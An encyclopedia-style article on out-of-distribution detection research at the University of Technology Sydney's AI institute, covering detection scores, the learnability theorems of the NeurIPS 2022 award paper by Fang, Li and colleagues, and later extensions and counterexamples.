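# Out-of-distribution detection research at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute and its NeurIPS 2022 award

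## The institute, its researchers and the detection problem, 2017 to 2021

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising inputs unlike those in a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into K classes. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as those examples, while OOD data belong to classes missing from them. The classifier must sort ID inputs correctly and flag OOD inputs after training only on ID data. Researchers at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute (AAII) of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), with colleagues elsewhere, have worked out conditions under which an algorithm can or cannot do this. Their best-known paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), by Fang, Li and colleagues, won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

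Detection is difficult partly because a classifier can assign a high probability to one of its classes even when the image belongs to none of them. A neural network that reads handwritten digits computes ten numbers (logits), one for each digit, and the softmax function turns them into ten probabilities that add up to one. If the network is given a photograph of an ankle boot, one of the ten digits still gets the highest probability, because there is no eleventh output for "not a digit". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it other images. The top probability averaged 92% for typeset letters and 91% for random noise, but only 86% for real digits that the network misread.

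In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with a user's selfie sent to a food classifier. They distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mainly concerns semantic shift. For classification tasks, they treat the term as generally interchangeable with "open-set recognition". The Sydney group published its first theory under a variant of that older name, "open-set learning".

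### The institute and the authors

According to UTS, the institute opened in March 2017 as the Centre for Artificial Intelligence, and the university renamed it and made it an institute in August 2020. It now has eight laboratories, 35 academic staff and more than 200 doctoral students, working on subjects including brain–computer interfaces and weather prediction. Jie Lu directed the centre from 2017 and has directed the institute since the change of name, according to Academia Europaea's *Jie Lu*. UTS (2026) still named her as its leader in July, in a report on a conference the institute hosted.

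Zhen Fang, first author of the 2022 paper, studied mathematics before earning a doctorate at UTS in 2021 under Lu and Guangquan Zhang. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the institute in 2022, and his own web page now lists him as a lecturer there. Feng Liu was a postdoctoral researcher under Lu in 2020 and 2021. He became a lecturer at the University of Melbourne in May 2022 and listed both affiliations on the paper. He has been a senior lecturer at Melbourne since August 2025 and remains a visiting fellow at AAII.

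Bo Han was at Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU) in 2022, and HKBU reported in 2026 that he was an associate professor there. He too has a UTS doctorate, and HKBU lists Ling Chen as one of his two advisers. UTS now lists Chen as the institute's research director. Yixuan Li was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2022 and still gave that address in April 2024, when a journal accepted the paper's extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The sixth author, Jiahua Dong, was at the Shenyang Institute of Automation and ETH Zurich.

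Li brought a different background to the collaboration, having helped to develop two of the three practical detectors that the theory later analysed.

### Three detection scores

The simplest detectors leave a trained classifier as it is, compute one number from its logits and flag the input as OOD if that number falls below a threshold. Write fₖ(x) for the logit of class k on input x. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability:

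maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

They had found that a single probability is a poor measure of confidence, but that OOD inputs still tend to receive lower probabilities than ID inputs. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, including Hendrycks, credit that work with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

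Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divided every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

At T = 1, this is the previous score. At a very large T, such as 1000, all K probabilities are close to 1/K, and the small differences that remain depend on how far the largest logit exceeds the average. Their full method, ODIN, also alters each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to affect ID images more than OOD images. The 2022 theory covers the temperature but not this alteration.

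The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, where the first author is Weitang Liu of the University of California, San Diego, and Li is the last. With the sign chosen so that a high value means ID, it is:

T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Suppose a handwritten 7 produces a logit of 12 for "7", 9 for "2" and 6 for each of the other eight digits, while the ankle boot produces logits of 6, 3 and 0 for the same digits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and the boot's logits are all lower by 6, so both images get the same maximum probability at any temperature. At T = 1, that probability is 93%, but the energy scores are 12.07 for the 7 and 6.07 for the boot.

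Something similar happens with real images. Liu and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared its scores for one CIFAR-10 image and one image from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The maximum softmax probabilities were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. At T = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction removes part of the signal.

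Two measures dominate comparisons of such scores. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random ID input x above a random OOD input x′, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(s(x) > s(x′)) + ½ P(s(x) = s(x′))

A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has an AUC of 100%. AUC requires no threshold and does not change with the share of OOD inputs in the test data. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit experiment, the AUC was 85% against typeset letters and 90% against noise, so the ranking was useful even where the probabilities were badly wrong.

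FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs that pass as ID when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. On one network, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% with CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped images from another collection, TinyImageNet, as OOD data. However, Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the alteration on 1,000 images held out from each OOD collection, and a detector facing unknown classes would not have such images for tuning. They report that which collection is used for tuning appears to matter little.

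The energy score needs no such tuning. It lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD collections from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUC only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On a collection of textures, FPR95 improved while AUC fell by more than three points, which can happen because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUC on all of them. Maximum softmax probability and energy are still used as baselines. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, includes both and reports that energy improves on softmax without retraining.

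### What "learnable" means

A detection method that works well on six image datasets may still fail on a seventh, so the Sydney group turned to PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard mathematical account of when learning from examples works.

In ordinary classification, an algorithm receives n labelled examples and picks a classifier from a fixed set, the hypothesis space. A classifier's risk is its expected loss on new inputs, for instance its probability of error. The hypothesis space is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, can meet any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the classifier it picks is within ε of the lowest risk in the space. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution of the data. In the "agnostic" version, which matters here,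 even the best classifier in the space may make errors.

Whether this is possible depends on the capacity of the hypothesis space. The usual measure of capacity for classifiers with two outputs is the VC dimension, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that accept one interval of the number line and reject the rest have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but with three points they cannot accept the outer two and reject the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally means that supervised learning will work.

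OOD detection requires some additions. All OOD inputs share one extra label, K + 1, so the hypothesis space now holds classifiers with K + 1 possible outputs. A domain is one pairing of an ID distribution with an OOD distribution, mixed in some proportion. The domain space is the set of domains on which a detector must succeed, and it can be as small as a single pairing or as large as every pairing there is. For a classifier h, the ID risk is the expected loss on ID inputs and the OOD risk the expected loss on OOD inputs. The α-risk combines them, for the case where a share α of test inputs is OOD:

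α-risk of h = (1 − α) × (ID risk of h) + α × (OOD risk of h)

The value of α can change which of two models has the lower α-risk. For example, a detector might be wrong on 5% of digits and accept 33% of other inputs, while a plain classifier might misclassify 1% of digits and never reject anything. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the α-risk is 5.3% for the detector and 2.0% for the plain classifier. If half the inputs are OOD, it is 19% for the detector and 50.5% for the plain classifier.

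Fang and colleagues in 2022 called OOD detection learnable, for a given domain space and hypothesis space, if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the space,

E[ risk of A(S) − lowest risk in the hypothesis space ] ≤ ε(n)

where S is a sample of n labelled ID inputs, E is the average over such samples, and both risks use the domain's own share of OOD inputs. A stronger version requires the same bound on the α-risk for every α from 0 to 1. The two coincide whenever the domain space contains each of its pairings in every proportion short of all-OOD, and the paper mostly works with spaces of that kind. One rate ε(n) has to serve for all domains. The yardstick is the best classifier available, not a perfect one, so learnability alone does not mean that detection is accurate.

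This differs from ordinary PAC learning because the sample S contains no OOD data and gives no information about α. Two domains with the same ID distribution but very different OOD distributions produce identical training samples, so the algorithm cannot adapt its choice to either one. A single classifier has to work for ankle boots, letters and noise, whether they make up a thousandth of the inputs or nearly all of them.

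### The open-set theory of 2021

*Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2021), presented at the conference ICML, was the group's first attempt at a guarantee. All five authors (Fang, Lu, Anjin Liu, Feng Liu and Zhang) were at AAII. The paper already uses the α-risk, with the terms "known" and "unknown" classes in place of ID and OOD. Earlier guarantees for open-set detection had required access to the test data during training, and the group aimed to remove that requirement.

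Examples of known classes give no direct measure of the risk on unknown ones, so the method generates artificial examples of unknown classes. It draws points from a distribution that covers the input space, such as a uniform one, and estimates at each point how dense the known classes are relative to that distribution. It treats points where this ratio is close to zero as unknown. Training then minimises the loss on the real examples plus a weighted loss on the artificial unknowns.

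In general, the difference between a classifier's α-risk on artificial unknown inputs and its α-risk on real ones is bounded by α times the sum of two terms. The first measures how much the real unknown inputs differ from the artificial ones, and the second is the combined error on both problems of the best single classifier. More training data reduces neither term. The researchers removed the gap with an assumption they call realization for unknown classes. It requires the hypothesis space to contain a classifier that separates known from unknown without error across the whole input space, and to be rich enough that any other classifier in it can adopt that boundary. Under this assumption, a classifier with the lowest α-risk on the artificial problem also has the lowest α-risk on the real one.

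The main theorem then puts the estimation error close to the order of 1/√n, the same as for ordinary supervised learning. It also assumes a bounded loss, a compact input space, a finite Natarajan dimension (the counterpart of VC dimension for more than two classes) and technical conditions on the densities. The paper calls the result "almost" agnostic PAC learnability because a small extra error ε₀ remains. This error can be fixed in advance at any positive value, however small, but each value needs its own algorithm. As the definition is worded, the number of examples required may also depend on the distribution, which is a weaker guarantee than the 2022 paper's single rate for all distributions.

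The experiments give the theory moderate support. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the error fell roughly as 1/√n. On real images, the resulting algorithm, AOSR, was competitive but did not always score highest. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, its F1 score (averaged over classes, where 1 is perfect) was 0.839 on cropped scenes from the LSUN collection, against 0.806 for the strongest rival, and 0.798 on cropped ImageNet pictures, against 0.840. AOSR also departs from the theory at an important step, because for speed it replaces the density-ratio estimator in the theorems with an outlier-scoring method called isolation forest. On the digit tasks, the theorems' estimator scored 0.855, against 0.910 with isolation forest.

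The separation assumption is the weak point. For the digit reader, it rules out any image that could equally be a 1 or a lower-case l, and it requires the hypothesis space to include a network that never mistakes a non-digit for a digit. In 2021 Fang and colleagues began their list of open problems with how to weaken the assumption and what happens without it, followed by whether full agnostic PAC learnability is possible. In the 2022 paper Fang, Lu and Feng Liu, now writing with Li, Dong and Han, called the assumptions of the earlier work "very strong and unpractical" and studied learnability without them.

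## The 2022 paper: when detection can and cannot be learned

Without the separation assumption, there may be no perfect boundary between ID and OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues therefore started from a necessary condition for learnability, which concerns how the α-risk changes with α, the share of test inputs that are OOD. They then checked which domain spaces and hypothesis spaces satisfy this condition.

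### The linear condition

An algorithm that receives only ID data cannot choose its classifier based on α. For a given number n of training examples, its expected ID risk and expected OOD risk are fixed, so its expected α-risk plotted against α is a straight line.

The target is the lowest α-risk in the hypothesis space. This can be a bent line, because different classifiers may be best at different values of α. If detection is learnable, the algorithm's straight lines come arbitrarily close to the target at every α as n grows. Straight lines can only converge to a straight line, so the target must be straight as well. This is the linear condition. For every domain in the domain space and every α from 0 up to (but not including) 1,

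lowest α-risk = (1 − α) × (lowest ID risk) + α × (lowest OOD risk)

Equivalently, for any tolerance, there must be one classifier whose ID risk and OOD risk are both within that tolerance of their lowest possible values. The argument needs a domain space that contains each pairing in every proportion. The paper's Theorem 1 justifies working with such spaces, because strong learnability in any domain space is equivalent to ordinary learnability in the same space with all the proportions added.

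The condition can fail even when there are only two possible inputs, a and b. Suppose ID inputs are equally likely to be a or b, OOD inputs are always b, and there is one ID class. The hypothesis space contains all four ways of accepting or rejecting the two inputs, and each error has a loss of 1.

| Classifier | ID risk | OOD risk | α-risk | α = 0.1 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a and b | 0 | 1 | α | 0.10 | 0.90 |
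| Accept a, reject b | 1/2 | 0 | (1 − α)/2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Reject a, accept b | 1/2 | 1 | (1 + α)/2 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Reject a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 − α | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are both 0, so the linear condition requires the lowest α-risk to be 0 for every α. Instead, it is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, which rises to 1/3 at α = 1/3 and then falls. Accepting both points is best at α = 0.1, and rejecting b is best at α = 0.9. More training data would not help, since α cannot be determined even from the exact ID distribution. Choosing between the two classifiers at random does not help either, because whatever odds the algorithm uses, its expected α-risk is at least 0.24 above the lowest value for at least one of these two values of α.

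The paper's one experiment shows the same effect with two-dimensional artificial data. Ten ID classes fill ten separate squares, and the OOD data fill a long rectangle. In one version the rectangle covers the upper half of every square, and in the other it lies far above them. Fang and colleagues trained a small network on 15,000 to 25,000 ID points and used the energy score to detect OOD points. The detector's α-risk changed linearly with α in both versions. The lowest possible α-risk did so only when the rectangle lay far away, so with overlap the detector could not match it at every α.

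If the domain space consists of one in-distribution and one OOD distribution, mixed in every proportion, the linear condition is also sufficient (Theorem 2). The algorithm in Fang and colleagues' proof uses only the number of training examples, n. For each n, it returns a classifier fixed in advance that comes within 2/n of both the lowest in-distribution risk and the lowest OOD risk. "Learnable" here means only that such an algorithm exists, and nobody could write this one down without already knowing what the OOD data look like.

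### Overlap and limited capacity

In the two-point example, the problem arises because both distributions can produce b. Theorem 3 extends this to any overlap, provided the hypothesis space can bring the ID risk and the OOD risk as close to zero as desired, though not necessarily with the same classifier. Every classifier must either accept or reject each input in the overlap. Accepting these inputs adds to the α-risk whenever α is above 0, and rejecting them adds to it whenever α is below 1. The lowest α-risk is therefore positive for every α between 0 and 1, but the linear condition requires it to be zero. Detection is unlearnable if the domain space contains even one such domain.

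A classifier that rejects every input has zero OOD risk, and with only one ID class, a classifier that accepts every input has zero ID risk. Neural networks can represent both, with or without the three scores, so any overlap between ID and OOD data makes one-class detection unlearnable (Theorem 12). If there are several ID classes and they overlap one another, no classifier has zero ID risk, so the proof no longer applies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some of these cases. Based on this conjecture, they suggest training with several ID classes when overlap with OOD data is unavoidable.

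Theorem 4 concerns the space of all domains, the setting of ordinary PAC learning. Here detection is unlearnable for every hypothesis space in which one classifier accepts an input that another rejects. The proof puts all the ID and OOD data on that input. The best available classifier accepts the input when α is below one half and rejects it when α is above one half, but the algorithm has no information about which case applies.

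It would be natural to exclude overlap and try again. The separate space contains every domain whose ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports. Theorem 5 shows that detection is still unlearnable there under three conditions:

- for each input, some classifier in the hypothesis space rejects it;
- the accept/reject rules have finite VC dimension;
- there is no upper limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept, as when one classifier accepts infinitely many.

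The classifiers that accept one interval of the number line, which have a VC dimension of 2, meet all three. Suppose ID inputs are equally likely to be 1 or 3, and OOD inputs are always 2. An interval covering all three points has zero ID risk, and an interval covering only 1 has zero OOD risk, but no interval has both. Although the ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, the lowest α-risk is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, as in the two-point example.

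The general proof relies on a similar gap. If the VC dimension is v, it starts with v + 2 points that a single classifier accepts. By Sauer's lemma, a standard result that limits how many patterns a hypothesis space can produce, some mix of acceptances and rejections of these points is missing from the space. The proof then treats that missing pattern as the truth, with ID data on the accepted points and OOD data on the rejected ones.

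The argument so far does not cover the case where no classifier in the space rejects all the OOD points together. The lowest OOD risk is then above zero, and the linear condition might hold. For this case, the proof considers other domains with the same ID data, each with all its OOD inputs at just one of those points. The training samples are the same in every domain, so a successful algorithm would have to reject each point almost always. It would then reject all of them at once, which no classifier in the space can do.

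Finite VC dimension helps in supervised learning but is an obstacle here, because the separate space includes every possible boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, and a hypothesis space with finite VC dimension cannot represent them all. A standard network of fixed size has finite VC dimension and can accept every input as in-distribution. Such networks therefore cannot learn detection in the separate space when the input space is infinite. Using a larger finite network or adding a softmax, temperature-scaled or energy score does not change this.

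### Where detection is learnable

The positive results restrict the inputs, the distributions or the distance between ID and OOD data.

| Setting | Main requirement | Networks and the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Finite input space, no overlap (Theorems 6, 7 and 10) | Almost every accept/reject rule is in the hypothesis space | Learnable with a large enough network |
| Finitely many ID distributions (Theorem 8) | Compatibility condition | Learnable exactly when the network or score satisfies the condition |
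| Bounded densities (Theorems 9 and 11) | Some classifier is perfect on each domain | With one ID class, learnable exactly when this requirement holds |
| Far-OOD data in a compact input space | Learnable ID classes and almost every accept/reject rule | A nearest-neighbour detector succeeds; Theorem 10 covers networks and scores if the space is finite |

Theorem 6 covers finite input spaces with one ID class. It assumes that the hypothesis space contains a rule that accepts every input and, for each input, a rule that rejects it. Detection is then learnable in the separate space if and only if the hypothesis space contains every accept/reject rule, except possibly the one that rejects everything. If any other rule were missing, the two-step argument from the proof of Theorem 5, with the missing rule taken as the truth, would show that detection is unlearnable.

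The proof of the other direction uses an algorithm that memorises the training data, accepting an input only if it exactly matches a training example. Because ID and OOD inputs do not overlap, the algorithm never accepts an OOD input, and its only errors are on ID inputs missing from the training data. For r possible inputs and n training examples, one of the paper's lemmas bounds the expected share of these missing inputs by r/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. Theorem 7 extends the result to multiple ID classes by applying an accept/reject rule first and then an ordinary classifier to the accepted inputs. It requires the loss for rejecting an ID input to be at least as large as the loss for putting it in the wrong class. Theorem 10 shows that, on a finite input space, some network architecture can represent every rule, as can any larger architecture that contains it.

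**Finitely many ID distributions.** The compatibility condition is stricter than the linear condition, which considers one pairing of ID and OOD distributions at a time. For each ID distribution and each tolerance, a single classifier must come within that tolerance of the lowest ID risk, and of the lowest OOD risk for every OOD distribution that the domain space pairs with that ID distribution. Suppose a hypothesis space contains only two classifiers, both of which read digits perfectly. One rejects letters but accepts ankle boots, and the other does the reverse. If the OOD data may be either all letters or all boots, each pairing satisfies the linear condition, because one of the classifiers handles it perfectly. Compatibility fails because neither classifier handles both pairings. Learning fails too, because the training data contain only digits and so provide no basis for choosing between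 the classifiers.

When the domain space contains finitely many ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if compatibility holds (Theorem 8). The excess risk can then shrink at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n. The algorithm in the proof stores a reference sample and a list of suitable classifiers for each ID distribution. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from pairwise similarities, to find the reference sample closest to its training data, then returns a classifier from the corresponding list.

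Fang and colleagues regard this as the most practical case, since researchers only collect finitely many datasets. The proof also requires that each ID distribution have a classifier, prepared in advance, that works on all of its possible OOD data. The theorem identifies when such classifiers exist but gives no method for finding them. The paper leaves open what determines learnability for an arbitrary domain space, though Fang and colleagues conjecture that it is compatibility, provided the hypothesis space is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense.

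**Bounded densities.** In this setting, an equal mixture of the ID and OOD data has a density between 1/b and b, for some constant b, relative to a fixed measure of finite total size, so the combined data leaves no part of the region too thinly populated. Theorem 9 also assumes that the hypothesis space has a finite Natarajan dimension and contains, for each domain, a classifier that makes no errors (the realizability assumption). Detection is then learnable, again at a rate close to 1/√n.

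The method resembles the group's 2021 algorithm. It scatters artificial points over the region and, among the classifiers that make no mistakes on the training data, picks one that rejects as many of these points as possible. A classifier that rejected much of the ID region would misclassify some training examples, so the rejected points must lie mostly outside it.

Realizability is close to the assumption that the 2022 paper criticised in the earlier work, but the paper adds a new proof that some cases require it. For networks and the three scores with one ID class, Theorem 11 shows that learnability, the linear condition, compatibility and realizability are equivalent, provided that each domain has a classifier that attains the lowest risk. These hypothesis spaces contain a classifier that accepts every input and one that rejects every input, so the lowest ID and OOD risks are both zero.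 The linear condition then makes the lowest overall risk zero too, so a perfect classifier exists. The result also holds for convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition.

In **far-OOD data**, every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance τ from every ID input. No input within τ of an ID training example can therefore be OOD, and finitely many such neighbourhoods are enough to cover a compact (closed and bounded) space. Fang and colleagues state that Theorem 7 extends to this case, and that a detector which accepts inputs close enough to their nearest training examples is consistent (its risk approaches the lowest possible). They do not print a proof of either statement.

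### What this means for images and scores

Digital images form a finite input space, as Theorem 10 requires, but the bound r/(en) is too loose to be useful for realistic training sets. An image in the MNIST format has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels each, which allows about 10^1888 different images. The bound falls below 1 only with more than 10^1887 training examples, and MNIST has 60,000.

A better algorithm could not avoid the problem, because an image missing from the training data may be ID in one domain and OOD in another, and the separate space contains both domains. The network would also need a VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, one less than the number of possible images. VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of weights, so such a network would need far more weights than there are atoms in the observable universe.

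The far-OOD result is an improvement because it replaces exact matches with near ones, but its worst-case guarantee is also weak. A lemma in the appendix bounds the expected distance from a new ID input to the nearest training example by a constant times n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, d is 784, so halving the bound takes about 10^236 times as many examples. Real digits are far more alike than in the worst case, so a nearest-neighbour detector can do much better in practice, though the theorem does not quantify how much better.

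These figures come from requiring one rate for every domain, including those in which the ID data are an arbitrary scatter of pixel patterns. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" and report that several negative results become positive under a less uniform definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues concluded more modestly from their theorems that no single detector will work everywhere and that different settings need different algorithms.

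They also present Theorems 10 and 11 as theoretical support for the softmax, temperature-scaled and energy scores, but this support is weak. The proof of Theorem 10 requires only that a score be above the threshold on some open region of logit values and below it on another. A large enough network can then produce whatever logits are needed to accept or reject each input. The energy score with its sign reversed would also meet this requirement, although it would rank inputs backwards on an ordinary trained classifier. The theorem therefore cannot explain why energy often beats softmax. It also doesn't address how people use these scores, because they train a network to tell the ID classes apart and apply the score afterwards.

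### Near-OOD detection and the award

Near-OOD data resemble ID data in content or style. The paper's examples include MNIST digits as ID data with Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures as OOD data, and CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. In some near-OOD tasks, the ID and OOD data may overlap, as when a handwritten 1 and a lower-case l produce the same image. Theorems 3 and 12 suggest that detection is unlearnable in such cases.

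When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data are close but do not overlap, neither those theorems nor the far-OOD result applies. Whether detection can be learned then depends on which domains and classifiers are allowed, and the theory gives no simple test based on how similar the two kinds of data are. Fang and colleagues called the feasibility of near-OOD detection an open question in the 2022 paper, and still did in the 2024 version, which adds parallel results for AUC.

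The paper received one of 13 Outstanding Paper awards in the main track at NeurIPS 2022. According to UTS, the conference had 10,411 submissions and accepted about a quarter of them. A2I2 (2022), an AI institute at Deakin University, attributes the same count to the programme co-chairs. UTS's later notice, *AJCAI2023 Emerging Researcher Award and Best Student Paper* (2023), misdates the award to NeurIPS 2023.

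In the conference's official announcement, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues praise the paper for showing that detection is learnable only under some conditions on the data and the models, for giving existing methods a theoretical grounding, and for raising new questions, such as those about near-OOD detection. They also say that practitioners can easily apply its impossibility theorems to judge whether detection is feasible. That is optimistic when in-distribution and OOD data might overlap, because checking for overlap requires knowing what the OOD data will look like.

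## Extensions, a refuted conjecture and new detectors, 2023 to 2026

The 2022 theorems concern risk, but researchers who compare detectors usually report AUC as well. So in 2024 Fang and colleagues added a parallel theory for AUC in the paper's extended version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### Learnability under AUC

Under AUC, the algorithm returns a ranking function, which gives every input a score. Detection is learnable if the expected AUC comes within ε(n) of the best AUC that any available ranking function achieves, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every domain. The share of OOD inputs, α, does not affect the AUC, because AUC always compares one ID input with one OOD input.

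This removes one of the obstacles from 2022. In the two-point example, where ID inputs are a or b with equal probability and OOD inputs are always b, ranking a above b gives an AUC of 0.75, because the ID input ranks higher in half the comparisons and ties in the other half. No ranking does better, so an algorithm that always returns this one is optimal whatever α is. The same argument applies to any single pair of ID and OOD distributions, even if they overlap.

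The difficulty returns when the same ID data can occur with different OOD data. If the OOD inputs were instead always a, the best ranking would put b above a, and the old ranking would have an AUC of only 0.25. Because the training data are the same in both cases, no algorithm can guarantee an AUC above 0.5.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a linear condition for AUC. For a fixed ranking function, the AUC against a mixture of two OOD distributions is the weighted average of the two separate AUCs. If detection is learnable, the best achievable AUC must behave in the same way:

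best AUC against the mixture = λ × (best AUC against the first) + (1 − λ) × (best AUC against the second)

where λ is the weight of the first distribution. In the example, an equal mixture of the two OOD distributions is identical to the ID distribution, so every ranking has an AUC of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.75.

Both of the main impossibility results carry over. In the space of all domains, detection is unlearnable under AUC if two available ranking functions put some pair of inputs in opposite orders. In the separate space, where ID and OOD data never overlap, it is unlearnable under three conditions:

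- for each input, some ranking function places it below all others;
- the pairwise comparisons have a finite VC dimension d;
- the input space has at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) elements.

The corresponding theorem for risk needs classifiers that accept an unlimited number of inputs, so the AUC version also covers some finite input spaces.

The positive results for AUC are weaker than those for risk. With bounded densities, the existence of a perfect ranking for each domain implies learnability for networks and the three scores, and learnability implies the linear condition. Fang and colleagues give no converse for either implication, whereas the matching statements for risk are equivalent when there is one ID class. They also give no AUC theorem for finitely many ID distributions, the case the 2022 paper presented as the most practical. They attribute both gaps to the linear condition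 for AUC, which is further from sufficient than the one for risk.

### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

Both versions of the theory require one rate for all domains. For each tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a single number of ID examples, N(ε, δ), must be enough for every domain in the space. Garov and Chaudhuri, of the University of California, San Diego, call this uniform learnability.

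In their non-uniform version, the algorithm determines when to stop drawing examples. It must eventually stop with probability 1, and its classifier must then meet the same ε and δ. No single N has to cover all domains, so the algorithm may need more examples when the ID data is spread over a large region than when it lies in a small one.

Garov and Chaudhuri's definitions differ from the 2022 ones in other ways that affect the comparison. They fix α and tell the algorithm its value, which can make detection learnable despite overlap. In the two-point example, an algorithm that knows α can accept b when α is 0.1 and reject it when α is 0.9. If every domain has a perfect classifier, knowing α makes no difference, because a low enough risk at one value of α means that the ID risk and the OOD risk are both low. Most of their paper concerns this case. They also don't require the algorithm to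 classify ID inputs, and they let it return any accept/reject rule, so detection can no longer fail because the hypothesis space has too little capacity.

### The counterexample and the conjecture

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that even with these freedoms, detection in the separate space is neither uniformly nor non-uniformly learnable. They compare two kinds of domain on the number line. In the first, ID inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and OOD inputs are always 2. In the second, the ID distribution has a gap of width w somewhere between 0 and 1, with the missing probability moved to the point 3, and OOD inputs are always at one point y inside the gap.

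Suppose that, on uniform data, the algorithm almost always stops within M examples. If w is much smaller than 1/M, those examples will probably all miss the gap, so the algorithm cannot tell the two domains apart. Let p be the probability that it accepts a point, averaged over all points between 0 and 1. Its ID risk on the uniform domain is then 1 − p. At least one point y has an acceptance probability of p or more, so the OOD risk on a domain with a narrow gap around y is at least about p. The two α-risks are therefore at least

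(1 − α)(1 − p) and, approximately, αp

A higher p lowers the first and raises the second. They are equal at p = 1 − α, where both are α(1 − α), and no algorithm can guarantee a lower expected risk across the separate space. When half the inputs are OOD, this bound is 25%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. When a tenth are OOD, it is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of a classifier that accepts everything.

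This result depends on the requirement to stop. Suppose a detector accepts every input within a radius r of a training example, and r shrinks slowly as the data grow. On any one domain with disjoint supports, the accepted region eventually covers nearly all the ID data, while the share of OOD data within r of the ID support falls to zero, so the risk tends to zero on every such domain. However, no algorithm can determine from the ID data when the risk is low enough to stop.

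Garov and Chaudhuri also use these domains to challenge a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues that compatibility determines learnability whenever the hypothesis space is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense. The proposed counterexample is a hypothesis space in which each classifier accepts every point from 0 to 1 except one. (Each classifier must also accept the point 3, which the printed definition omits.) This space has VC dimension 1 because no classifier rejects two points of the interval. For each domain, some classifier makes no errors, yet detection is unlearnable.

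However, their restatement of the conjecture weakens the compatibility condition by allowing a different classifier for each domain. The original requires one classifier to work for all the OOD distributions that can accompany a given ID distribution. In the example, the OOD point can be anywhere in the gap, and a classifier that rejects only one point does not work for every position. The original condition therefore fails, and the original conjecture correctly implies that detection is unlearnable.

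A slightly larger hypothesis space does refute the original conjecture. In this space, each classifier rejects at most one interval between 0 and 1, instead of exactly one point. The VC dimension is 2, so supervised learning still works. For each ID distribution with a gap, the classifier that rejects exactly the gap is perfect wherever the OOD point lies, so compatibility holds. The domains are unchanged, and detection is still unlearnable. Compatibility is therefore not sufficient for learnability in general, even for hypothesis spaces of very low capacity.

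None of this contradicts the 2022 theorem on bounded densities. If all the OOD data are at y, the density stays below the limit b only if the theorem's fixed measure gives y a weight of at least 1/(2b). Since y can be any point between 0 and 1, infinitely many points would need this weight, making the total infinite, which the theorem rules out. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a modified construction can avoid point masses. The OOD data then occupy ever narrower intervals, and their density exceeds any fixed b.

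### Where non-uniform learning succeeds

The positive results build on a cautious rule that accepts an input only if no domain consistent with the training data could produce it as OOD. This rule never accepts an OOD input. Whether the accepted region grows to cover the ID data depends on which assumptions the algorithm may use.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
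| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| OOD data more than τ from ID data | Yes | Yes if the ID region has a known maximum size, otherwise not in general |
| Disjoint supports, smooth ID or OOD density | Yes | Yes if the ID region has a known maximum size, otherwise not in general |
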